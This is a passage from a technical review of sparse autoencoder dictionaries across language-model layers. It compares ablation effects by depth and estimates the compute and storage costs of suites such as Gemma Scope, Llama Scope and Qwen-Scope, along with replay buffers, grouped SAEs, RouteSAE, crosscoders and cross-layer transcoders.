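The full tests covered five models and seven sets of dictionaries, one for nearly every layer, for a total of 208 layers. At 178 of them, deleting single-token latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison latents, after a correction for the number of tests. In Gemma 2 9B this was true at all 42 layers, in Llama-3.1 8B at 31 of 32, and in DeepSeek-R1 8B at 28 of 32. The smaller Gemma models had two sets of dictionaries each, from the Gemma Scope releases and from independent researchers who used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK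 that fixes L0 on average instead of on every token:

| Model and dictionaries | Significant layers | Mean logit change, first quarter of layers | Mean logit change, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |

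In all four cases, deleting a latent in the last quarter of the model had a 3 to 30 times larger effect, so later latents don't seem less important, at least on this measure.

The measure is narrow, though. A latent for "Cruz" fires on the word "Cruz", so the test measures how much deleting the latent lowers the probability of a second "Cruz" straight after the first. The model rarely uses the word for that purpose. The Gemma models also use the same matrix to look up a token's starting vector and to score it as the next token. Because the study selected latents whose directions resemble that vector, deleting one lowers the token's score almost automatically unless later layers compensate, and few layers remain to do so near the end of the model.

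The study partly addresses this. It compared single-token latents with other latents whose directions were about as similar to a token's starting vector, and the difference was still significant in eight of nine tests. This supports the claim that single-token latents matter more than similar ones, but it doesn't show how much of the rise with depth comes from the test itself. Henry's ablations of concept directions had a related problem.

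Deleting a latent in the first quarter of the model disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as deleting one in the last quarter. But early layers also have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, an average of 22.5 layers follow each of the first six layers and 2.5 follow each of the last six, a ninefold difference. The effect per later layer may therefore be similar in both quarters.

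#### The choice of dictionary can matter more than depth

In Gemma 3 1B, deleting an early BatchTopK latent changed the logit by 0.070 on average, compared with 0.043 for a late Gemma Scope latent. Using different dictionaries for early and late layers could therefore reverse the apparent trend.

The study also checked whether other latents compensate for a deleted one. It applied the logit lens at the same layer and counted how often the token stayed within about twice its rank before the deletion. It did so for 62–71% of latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2, and for 96–98% in the Llama Scope dictionaries. The full tests used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, so the gap could come from the models as well as the dictionaries.

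Comparisons within one model are more informative, but their results are also mixed. For 627 pairs of latents matched by token in the smaller Gemma models, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than Gemma Scope latents, which use JumpReLU. A more controlled comparison at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, with 142 latents and the same width, slightly favoured JumpReLU over TopK. The activation function alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, which might come from other parts of the training, such as the text or the width.

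Which parts of a model seem important also depends on how researchers estimate importance. Li and Subramani looked for the parts of five models that mattered most for six tasks, using two methods that approximate what would happen if a part's activation came from a slightly altered prompt. Most of the attention heads, MLPs and neurons they found were in the later layers, but one method picked more from early layers than the other did. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had a rank correlation of only 0.36.

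They repeated the analysis with dictionary latents in Gemma 2 2B and found that a latent can matter for one prompt without mattering for the task as a whole. One task was to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". When they deleted the 256 latents important for at least half of the prompts, the model still got every answer right, but deleting each prompt's own most important latents made the correct name far less likely. The shared latents probably represented the sentence template, while the latents that identified the name differed from prompt to prompt.

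Poor reconstruction also limits causal tests like theirs. When they deleted latents, they left the reconstruction error in place so that the dictionary itself wouldn't disturb the model. At layer 22 that error held 53% of the variance on these prompts, and deleting latents couldn't show whether the model was using any of it. A weak effect in a late layer could therefore mean that the model relies on information the dictionary didn't capture.

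#### Latents that only look important

Massive activations can distort causal tests too. Suppose a token's activation is (100, 0, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. A dictionary could represent it with one latent along (1, 0, 0), or with two latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with an activation of about 83. The second coordinates of the two latents cancel, so the sum is again (100, 0, 0). TopK doesn't penalize using two latents instead of one, as long as the total number of active latents stays within its limit.

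If we delete one of the two latents, the reconstruction becomes (50, −67, 0) or (50, 67, 0). The model then receives a large sideways component that was never in its activations, and its predictions get worse. The damage comes mainly from breaking the cancellation, but it makes the latent look important. A dictionary trained with another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), neither of which matches a latent in the first pair.

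Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real dictionaries. In five models, about 43 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in a dictionary trained with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, deleting one of the top 50 raised the prediction loss by 0.054 on average. When they excluded latents that overlapped with the dominant direction from the ranking, the average for the new top 50 was 0.006.

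The size of the problem depends on the layer. These are the shares of the top 50 latents in Pythia-1.4B that had a match in another run:

| Layer | Variance along the dominant direction | Ordinary dictionary | Dictionary trained without the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93–94% | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93–94% | 8% | 92% |
| 23 (last) | 11% | 96% | No improvement |

A ranking of latents by importance would be far more trustworthy at the last layer of this model than in the middle, where many researchers have trained their dictionaries. Gemma 2 had little of this problem even in its middle layers, and so did dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. That penalty is larger for the two-latent solution because its activations add up to more.

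This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents that recur across runs matter most. But Delisle and Tan found the reversal only at the very top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, more important latents were slightly more likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues removed large groups of latents, so a few dozen misleading ones would have had little effect on their result. But someone who picks the top 50 latents at a middle layer for closer study could end up with almost only misleading ones.

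## What does it cost to cover every layer?

Training a wide dictionary at each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers takes about 42 times as much compute as training one at a single layer. The amount of compute depends mainly on how wide the dictionaries are, how many layers and sites they cover, and how much text they train on. A layer's depth makes little difference, because a single run of the model produces the activations for every layer.

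### A cost model for Gemma 2 9B

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 131,072 latents on the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a width that Lieberum and colleagues used at every layer of this model. Each activation has 3,584 numbers. The encoder and the decoder each have one weight for every combination of a latent and one of those numbers, so with d for the activation size and M for the width,

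parameters ≈ 2 × d × M = 2 × 3,584 × 131,072 ≈ 0.94 billion

Training a network takes roughly six operations (multiplications or additions) per parameter per token, two to calculate the output and four to work out how each weight should change. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of this width on 8 billion tokens, which gives

training ≈ 6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

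The researcher also has to run Gemma on those 8 billion tokens to get the activations. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token, and Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters, so this takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

Saving the activations at 32-bit precision (four bytes per number) takes 8 billion × 3,584 × 4 bytes, or about 104 tebibytes (TiB, about 1.1 trillion bytes each). Lieberum and colleagues give about 100 TiB.

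| Arithmetic for one site, 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens | One layer | All 42 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary parameters | 0.94 billion | 39 billion |
| Operations to train the dictionaries | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to run Gemma | up to 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Storage for activations | 104 TiB | 4.3 PiB |

The estimates fit the timings in the same paper. One training step at this width processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's processors for neural networks. By the rule of six, a step takes 2.3 × 10¹³ operations. At the reported utilisation of 50.8%, each chip would have a peak speed of about 126 trillion operations per second, close to Google's published figure of 123 trillion. At this rate, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, and training all 42 dictionaries one after another on the same chips would take about six weeks.

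The rule of six assumes that the software multiplies by every weight, even those of inactive latents. Only the encoder's first step has to cover every latent, so software that skips inactive latents everywhere else could cut the training compute to as little as a sixth.

### Does a deeper layer cost more?

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an activation has 3,584 numbers at every layer from 1 to 42. A dictionary for the last layer therefore takes as much training and storage as one for the first, if both have the same width and are trained on the same text.

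Depth affects only the compute needed to produce the activations. Collecting them at layer 5 takes about 5/42 of the compute of a full run, because the model can stop there. But a full run produces activations for all 42 layers, so the 42 dictionaries can share it. This shared run adds only about 8% to the compute needed to train them.

If someone trains a dictionary at only one layer, a deeper layer takes more compute because Gemma has to be run up to that layer. Running Gemma that far and training the dictionary takes about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations for the first layer, 1.2 × 10²⁰ for the middle one and 1.9 × 10²⁰ for the last, which is almost four times as many as for the first. If a team ran Gemma separately for each of the 42 layers, those runs would take about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in total, more than training the dictionaries.

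Early layers may need more training tokens than later ones, as they did in GPT-2 small. If that holds for larger models, training each layer fully would take more compute for the early layers.

Width matters far more, because doubling it doubles the number of parameters and the training compute, although storage stays the same. Wider dictionaries also tend to be trained on more text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for 16,384 latents, 8 billion for most other widths and 16 billion for 1,048,576 latents. A dictionary of the largest size is eight times as wide as the one in the table and is trained on twice as much text, so it takes 16 times as much training compute, and three of them would take more than all 42 of the narrower dictionaries.

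### What do linear probes cost?

A linear probe has one weight for each of the 3,584 numbers in an activation, so probes for 1,000 concepts at all 42 layers would have 1,000 × 42 × 3,584 weights, or about 150 million. That is less than a sixth of the parameters in a single dictionary.

Training the probes takes little compute. Suppose each of the 1,000 concepts has 1,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens. Running Gemma on these 100 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, an eightieth of what the dictionaries need. Saving only the activation of each text's last token at every layer takes about 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Fitting all 42,000 probes with 100 passes over their examples takes about 9 × 10¹³ operations, roughly as many as four training steps for one SAE.

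Saving compute is therefore no reason to probe only a few layers. The main expense in this example is a million labelled texts, and the same labels can be used for every layer.

### Does the model match real projects?

Lieberum and colleagues report that their suite took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of six its training took 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The suite therefore took over 6.3 × 10²² operations.

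Applying the cost model to every dictionary in their main release, with activation sizes of 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 4,608 for Gemma 2 27B, gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations. The team trained several versions of each dictionary with different levels of sparsity, which raises the total from over 400 to over 2,000, or about five versions of each. Multiplying by five gives 5.9 × 10²², or 19% of GPT-3's training compute. That is close to the reported figure, although the wide dictionaries may not have had exactly five versions each.

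Six of the roughly 430 dictionaries in the main release have 1,048,576 latents, and those six took about 30% of this compute. The 126 narrowest dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B took about 3%. The team trained the widest dictionaries at only three layers of each model. Training dictionaries that wide on the residual stream at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, at one level of sparsity, would have taken about 3 × 10²² operations, two and a half times as much as the whole main release.

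The storage estimate of 12.8 PiB for three sites at 42 layers is also consistent with reported usage. Lieberum and colleagues report about 17 PiB for Gemma 2 2B and 9B together, which leaves a plausible 4 PiB or so for the 2B model. Spare data, the 27B model and dictionaries trained on 16 billion tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

#### Larger suites

The successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for it, roughly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. The 27B model has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers. By the formula above, SAEs with 262,144 latents at three sites per layer have about 0.5 trillion parameters at one sparsity level, which is consistent with a total above 1 trillion.

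McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at every layer, but they used a million latents at only four layers of each model. They reduced the training needed for the chat models' dictionaries by starting from those they had already trained for the base models. They also released some dictionaries that span several layers. The parameter count of these dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers they cover.

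*Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covers all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each layer has dictionaries of two sizes, about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, for the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and a transcoder, which gives 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries. By the formula, these have about 170 billion parameters in total.

They kept the number down by training only one version for each combination of layer, site and width. Because TopK sets L0 directly, they didn't need several versions to find a suitable sparsity. The drawback is that researchers can't compare layers by their curves of error against L0, which the Gemma suites allow.

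The Qwen team at Alibaba saved compute by covering only the residual stream. Their *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has two dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models. The models have 272 layers in total, so the suite contains 544 dictionaries, which together have about 250 billion parameters.

This suite also shows that dictionaries for a larger model don't always take more compute to train. Its largest model has 35 billion parameters but uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of them. That model's activations have 2,048 numbers, the same as the 1.7B model's. Training a dictionary for one layer therefore takes the same compute for both models, given equal width and equal amounts of text. Covering every layer takes more compute for the larger model because it has 40 layers instead of 28.

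#### Small projects

Covering every layer can take little compute if the model and the dictionaries are small. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained dictionaries at all 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in cells instead of text. Each activation has 1,152 numbers, and each dictionary has 4,608 latents.

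The stored activations for the whole model came to 336.4 GB, which matches the cost model (4,056,351 positions × 1,152 numbers × 4 bytes × 18 layers). Kendiukhov trained the dictionaries on only a million positions per layer. One pass over them takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations for all 18 dictionaries, less than a millionth of the estimate for Gemma 2 9B.

Researchers who study language models on one or two GPUs usually use less text and fewer layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of models that generate text by diffusion, used two GPUs and 150 million tokens to train 36 SAEs per model, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity. Each SAE took 449 MB on disk. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that size is consistent with a width of 16,384, which needs 448 MiB at 32-bit precision.

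*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of how to control a model's style, trained its dictionaries on a single GPU. Each had 131,072 latents, as many as the dictionary in the cost model, but was trained on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion. Training one for Llama-3.1 8B therefore took 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a fourteenth as many as in the Gemma example. Running the full language model to produce the activations would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice as many as training the dictionary.

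These are the projects that tried to cover every layer:

| Project | Models | Sites per layer, including transcoders | Widths at every layer | Dictionaries | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with a few layers of 27B | 3, or 4 for some | 16k and 64k, or 16k and 128k | Over 400, or over 2,000 with every sparsity level | About 220 billion at one sparsity level (arithmetic) |
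| McDougall and colleagues | Five sizes of Gemma 3 | 4 | 16k and 256k | Several per site and layer | Over 1 trillion |
| He, Shu and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 4 | 32k and 128k | 256 | About 170 billion (arithmetic) |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen models | 1 | 32k to 128k | 544 (arithmetic) | About 250 billion (arithmetic) |
| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | 1 | 4,608 | 18 | About 0.2 billion (arithmetic) |

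### Why store activations at all?

A language model trains on token numbers, which take a few bytes each. An SAE for Gemma 2 9B trains on activations of 14,336 bytes each, and its training steps are very short because it has only one hidden layer. Each step uses a batch of 4,096 activations, or about 59 million bytes. At 45 milliseconds per step, the disks have to supply about 1.2 GiB per second, consistent with Lieberum and colleagues' statement that training one SAE needs more than 1 GiB per second. If the disks are slower, the processors sit idle.

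Training five dictionaries with different levels of sparsity at the same site would require about 6 GiB per second if each read the data separately. To avoid this, Lieberum and colleagues put the activations for each site and layer on shared servers, which kept batches in memory and sent them to all the training runs at that site. When a run fell behind, the servers could reread the data to supply the batches it had missed.

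The alternative to storing activations is to run the language model during training and discard each activation after use. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The ratio depends on the model and on disk and processor prices, but they expect storage to be cheaper in general. Storage also let them retrain a dictionary whenever they wanted to try another setting.

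Regenerating activations makes more sense for a team that has little disk space or slow disks, or that already knows which dictionaries it wants. But to share one run of the model between all layers without storing anything, the team has to train all the dictionaries at the same time. The 42 dictionaries in the example have 39 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that a common training algorithm keeps, they would need about 630 GB of memory. A team with fewer processors can store the activations and train one layer at a time.

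Storing activations at lower precision is an easy way to save space. He, Shu and colleagues used a 16-bit format for their activations and cite Lieberum and colleagues' finding that it performs about as well as 32-bit. For Gemma 2 9B, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit would reduce the storage for three sites from 12.8 PiB to 6.4 PiB.

### Replaying a smaller set of activations

A team can save much more by storing fewer activations and using each one several times. Koriagin and colleagues tested this on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of different activations in the stored set, called the buffer. With 1.28 billion training tokens, for example, they could train a dictionary on 1.28 billion activations once each or on 20 million activations 64 times each.

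Very small buffers reduced the explained variance. With 128 million training tokens, a dictionary of 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance with a buffer of 1 million activations and 63.9% when every activation was new. But the score levelled off well before every activation was new. The next table gives the smallest buffer that scored within 0.5 percentage points of the best explained variance, followed by the next larger size tested, with storage savings in brackets.

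| Width | 128 million training tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8–16 million (8–16 times) | 20–40 million (16–32 times) | 20–40 million (32–64 times) |
| 32k | 16–32 million (4–8 times) | 40–80 million (8–16 times) | 40–80 million (16–32 times) |
| 64k | 16–32 million (4–8 times) | 80–160 million (4–8 times) | 80–160 million (8–16 times) |
| 128k | 16–32 million (4–8 times) | 80–160 million (4–8 times) | 160–320 million (4–8 times) |

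Koriagin and colleagues summarise this as a saving of 8 to 64 times, based on the smaller buffer in each cell. For a cautious researcher who chose the larger buffer, the saving would be 4 to 32 times.

The widest dictionaries save the least. At the largest training budget, doubling the width roughly doubled the buffer it needed. To explain this, Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula for how many fresh activations a replayed buffer is worth:

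N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of different activations, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* measures how many extra passes remain useful. In their fit, R* falls as width grows. If the formula takes widths in thousands, which roughly reproduces their scores, R* is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. Replaying 20 million activations 64 times is then equivalent to using about 470 million fresh ones for the 16,000-latent dictionary, but only about 180 million for the 128,000-latent one.

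A dictionary also can't learn a concept from replay if the concept is missing from the buffer. If a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens and tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer of U activations doesn't contain it is (1 − p)^U. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a buffer of 20 million. Missing it would barely change the explained variance, because such a rare concept accounts for very little of the variance.

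#### How much would replay save for Gemma 2 9B?

If a buffer of 160 to 320 million activations were enough for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, storage would fall from 104 TiB per site and layer to 2–4 TiB. But the buffer required at this width was still growing between the two largest training budgets. If it kept growing in proportion to the training tokens, the saving would stay at 4 to 8 times, leaving 13–26 TiB per site and layer. Koriagin and colleagues tested at most 1.28 billion training tokens, about a sixth of the 8 billion in the example, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

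When a team covers every layer, replay reduces compute much less than it reduces storage. For a single dictionary at the last layer, reusing each activation eight times cuts total operations by about two-thirds, because running Gemma takes most of them. For all 42 layers, it cuts the total by about 6%, because the dictionaries already share one run of Gemma and each still needs its full training. These are estimates from operation counts, and Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times.

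Their evidence that the method works at other depths is encouraging but limited. Explained variance rose and then levelled off in the same way at layers 5, 15 and 25, but they tested only one width and one training budget across layers. They also ran each setting only once, so some differences could be due to chance. The number of activations needed can depend on the type of text. A dictionary of 32,000 latents needed 80 million activations from mathematical text but 40 million from Python code, although code also needed 80 million with a stricter tolerance of 0.25 percentage points.

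A team that wants to cover every layer should therefore test a few buffer sizes at an early, a middle and a late layer before deciding how much to store.

### Does a small amount of data find the same latents?

Explained variance can level off while the latents are still changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million. The experiments used one middle layer each from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

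Many of the usual scores held up well with far fewer activations. One dictionary for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss with 5 million activations and 98.9% with 500 million. Its automated interpretation score was 0.852 with the smaller set and 0.866 with the larger one. Gao and colleagues showed that loss recovered is a forgiving measure, so the first comparison probably understates how much quality was lost with the smaller set.

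The individual latents were much less stable. The next table gives the share that matched a reference latent by Paulo and Belrose's test, a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder directions:

| Model | Type of dictionary | 5 million activations | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU with L1 penalty | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
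| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU with L1 penalty | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU with L1 penalty | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The results look much better under a looser test. For the Gemma BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million activations, the encoder and decoder directions had the same best-matching reference latent in 67% of cases. But these matches can be poor. In one ReLU dictionary, a latent for medical words matched a reference latent for mathematical expressions and code.

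Even a perfect substitute for the reference dictionary might not share 100% of its latents, because dictionaries that differed only in their seed shared 30–42% in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The 29% share at 50 million activations could therefore be fairly close to the most one can expect, but seed differences can't explain the 2% share at 5 million. Training two reference dictionaries with different seeds would show how large the remaining gap is.

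It is also unclear how much of the change comes from the data alone. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but also says that training used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, and one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. If the small runs had so few steps, their latents may not have converged, and training on the same activations more than once might improve the match.

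The study therefore doesn't contradict Koriagin and colleagues, who gave every dictionary in a comparison the same amount of training. But they measured reconstruction, interpretability and related scores, and didn't test whether a replayed buffer produces the same latents as fresh data. Until someone tests this, replay is safer for comparing reconstruction between layers than for listing a model's concepts.

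#### Choosing which activations to keep

*Diminishing Returns* also compares training on randomly chosen activations with training on a more varied set, built by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already picked. The varied set raised the interpretability score in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. In Gemma 2 2B, the 5 million activations picked this way were on average 29% larger than those in the full data, so the dictionaries were trained on an unusual sample.

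Varied samples could therefore distort a comparison between layers, especially in layers where a few massive activations dominate the variance. Random samples avoid this problem because their distribution of sizes was almost the same as the full data's at every budget.

Too little data could also inflate the count of distinct concepts. If dictionaries trained on less data learn less reproducible latents, neighbouring layers will probably have fewer matches, and more latents will look new. In the earlier example with 26 layers of 16,384 latents, lowering the share of latents with a match from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the distinct total from about 139,000 to 303,000. A team that cut training data to save money could therefore count more than twice as many concepts in the same model.

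## Can layers share a dictionary or do without one?

Neighbouring layers can share a dictionary. In small models, sharing cut training compute roughly in half and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Dictionaries that follow a concept from layer to layer usually need more weights than separate ones, because each latent has its own direction at every layer it covers. Researchers can also skip dictionaries and read the neurons in the model's MLPs. These neurons do surprisingly well on standard tests, but researchers disagree about how many have one clear meaning.

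### One dictionary for several similar layers

In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) divide a model's layers into groups and train one SAE per group. This is a compromise between training an SAE for every layer and training a single one for the whole model, as Lawson and colleagues do with their multi-layer SAE.

To form the groups, they run 10 million tokens through the model and measure the average angle between a token's residual-stream activations at each pair of layers. Every layer starts as its own group. The method then repeatedly merges the two groups whose most dissimilar layers are closest in angle. To decide how many groups to keep, they use

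AMAD(G) = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_G) / G

Here G is the number of groups and D_g is the largest distance between any two layers in group g. They pick the smallest G for which this average is below 0.2. The distance is the angle divided by 180 degrees, so 0.2 means 36 degrees.

During training, each token supplies an activation from one randomly chosen layer in the group. Every dictionary trains on 1 billion activations, however many layers its group has. If running the model takes A operations and training one dictionary takes T, the total number of operations falls from A + LT to A + GT, where L is the number of layers and G is the number of groups.

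| Model | Layers | Groups | Operations, one SAE per layer | Operations, one SAE per group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

These savings look slightly too high. Ghilardi and colleagues leave the last layer out of every group because its reconstruction errors follow a different pattern, and they say it needs its own SAE. The grouped totals don't seem to include that extra SAE. Adding it would lower the savings to about 35%, 50% and 48%.

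Quality fell only slightly. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 1.5 percentage points. When the model ran on the reconstructed activations, its prediction loss was about 6% above normal, roughly 0.6 points more than with separate dictionaries. Interpretability scores hardly changed, although the researchers scored only 64 latents per dictionary.

Giving every layer its own narrower dictionary saves the same compute, but it raised the prediction loss by 7.1–8.1%, compared with 5.9–6.4% for groups of layers sharing a dictionary. Groups of equal size did nearly as well as groups based on angles, and in the smallest model they preserved predictions better. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sharing a dictionary at all, and the exact grouping matters less.

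Using 21 dictionaries of 131,072 latents instead of 42 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would cut total operations by just under half. It would also halve the storage if the team chose a layer for each token before saving its activations. But Ghilardi and colleagues tested only Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. A shared latent also has a single direction, so it can't accurately represent a concept whose direction changes between layers in the group.

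### A router that picks one layer per token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one dictionary and a small network, the router, that selects which layer the dictionary reads for each token. The router adds up the token's residual-stream activations from all the layers it covers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get one score per layer. It then converts the scores into probabilities and picks the most probable layer. The dictionary reconstructs that layer's activation, scaled by the layer's probability. Training adjusts both the router and the dictionary together.

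The router adds very few weights. Shi and colleagues used the middle half of Llama-3.2-1B's layers, for which the router needs fewer than 20,000 weights, while an ordinary dictionary has tens of millions.

With 64 active latents per token, the RouteSAE method found 22.5% more interpretable latents than the ordinary SAEs in the comparison, and its interpretability score was 22.3% higher. A latent counted only if it fired above a fixed strength in at least four contexts. GPT-4o then rated 100 latents from each dictionary.

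Much of this advantage may come from access to several layers, because the ordinary SAEs read only layer 11. A router that picked layers at random sometimes found more latents than the trained one, and its latents scored higher than those of the ordinary SAEs. But the trained router had the best interpretability scores, and the number of latents it found fell more slowly as more latents were allowed to be active.

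RouteSAE describes each token at only one layer, so it doesn't replace a dictionary at every layer. If the router picks layer 5 for the word "pain", we learn nothing about how layer 10 represents it. The method is useful for finding interpretable latents anywhere in the model, but it can't compare what different layers represent.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder latent has one activation per token but a separate direction for each layer. A French latent could point along (1, 0) at layer 5 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 6, so it can follow a concept as its direction turns. In the standard version,

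f = σ(W_enc,1 x₁ + … + W_enc,L x_L + b)

x̂_l = W_dec,l f + b_l

The encoder combines the activations x₁ to x_L from all layers into one set of latents f, and each layer has its own decoder.

A crosscoder with M latents needs an encoder and a decoder for each of the L layers it covers, so it has as many weights as L separate SAEs with M latents each. But it has only M latents to interpret, while the separate SAEs have L × M.

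This comparison unfairly favours the crosscoder, which has to cover the concepts of every layer and so probably needs to be wider than any single SAE. In the earlier example with 26 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each, an assumed 70% overlap between neighbouring layers left 139,264 distinct latents. A crosscoder with that many latents would have 8.5 times as many weights as all 26 dictionaries together.

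Shi and colleagues also tried a crosscoder and found only about 200 interpretable latents, compared with over 3,000 for an ordinary TopK SAE. This is weak evidence against the design, because they had to write their own version from the published description and suspect that their threshold for firing strength was too high for the crosscoder.

McDougall and colleagues kept their crosscoders smaller by training them on only four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and can write only to that layer and later ones. If the latents are spread evenly over the four layers, each has one encoder vector and an average of 2.5 decoder vectors. An SAE latent has one of each, so the crosscoder needs 1.75 times as many weights per latent.

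### Why cross-layer transcoders cost more

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent at layer 4 reads the input to that layer's MLP and can add to the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The reconstruction for one layer is therefore a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_l = W_(1→l) f₁ + W_(2→l) f₂ + … + W_(l→l) f_l + b_l

Suppose every layer has M latents and each activation has d numbers. A transcoder for one layer has an encoder and a decoder with dM weights each, so separate transcoders for L layers need 2dML weights.

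A CLT has the same encoders, with dML weights in total. A latent at layer 1 needs L decoder vectors, a latent at layer 2 needs L − 1, and a latent at the last layer needs one. These add up to L(L + 1)/2, so the decoders have dM × L(L + 1)/2 weights. Together with the encoders, that gives

CLT weights = dML + dML(L + 1)/2 = dML(L + 3)/2

Dividing by 2dML gives a ratio of (L + 3)/4. A CLT therefore has 7.25 times as many weights as separate transcoders in a 26-layer model and 16.25 times as many in a 62-layer one.

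For the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, separate transcoders, one per layer with 262,144 latents each, would together have about 175 billion weights. A CLT with the same width at each layer would have 2.8 trillion. At 16 bytes per weight during training, the CLT would need about 45 terabytes of memory.

The next table compares the designs for a model with the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. All the figures are calculated rather than measured.

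| Design | Latents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE or transcoder at every layer, 16,384 latents each | 425,984 | 2.0 billion |
| One SAE for each of 10 groups of layers | 163,840 | 0.8 billion |
| RouteSAE | 16,384 | 0.08 billion |
| Crosscoder over all layers | 16,384 | 2.0 billion |
| Crosscoder as wide as the estimated number of distinct latents | 139,264 | 16.7 billion |
| CLT with 16,384 latents at each layer | 425,984 | 14.2 billion |

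#### How Gemma Scope 2 reduced the cost

McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The CLTs have about 262,000 or 524,000 latents. These are probably totals across all layers, because with that many latents per layer, the CLTs for the 1B base model would have more than a trillion weights combined, about the total the team gives for its whole suite. If they are totals, the smaller CLT for the 1B model has about 10,000 latents per layer and 4.4 billion weights.

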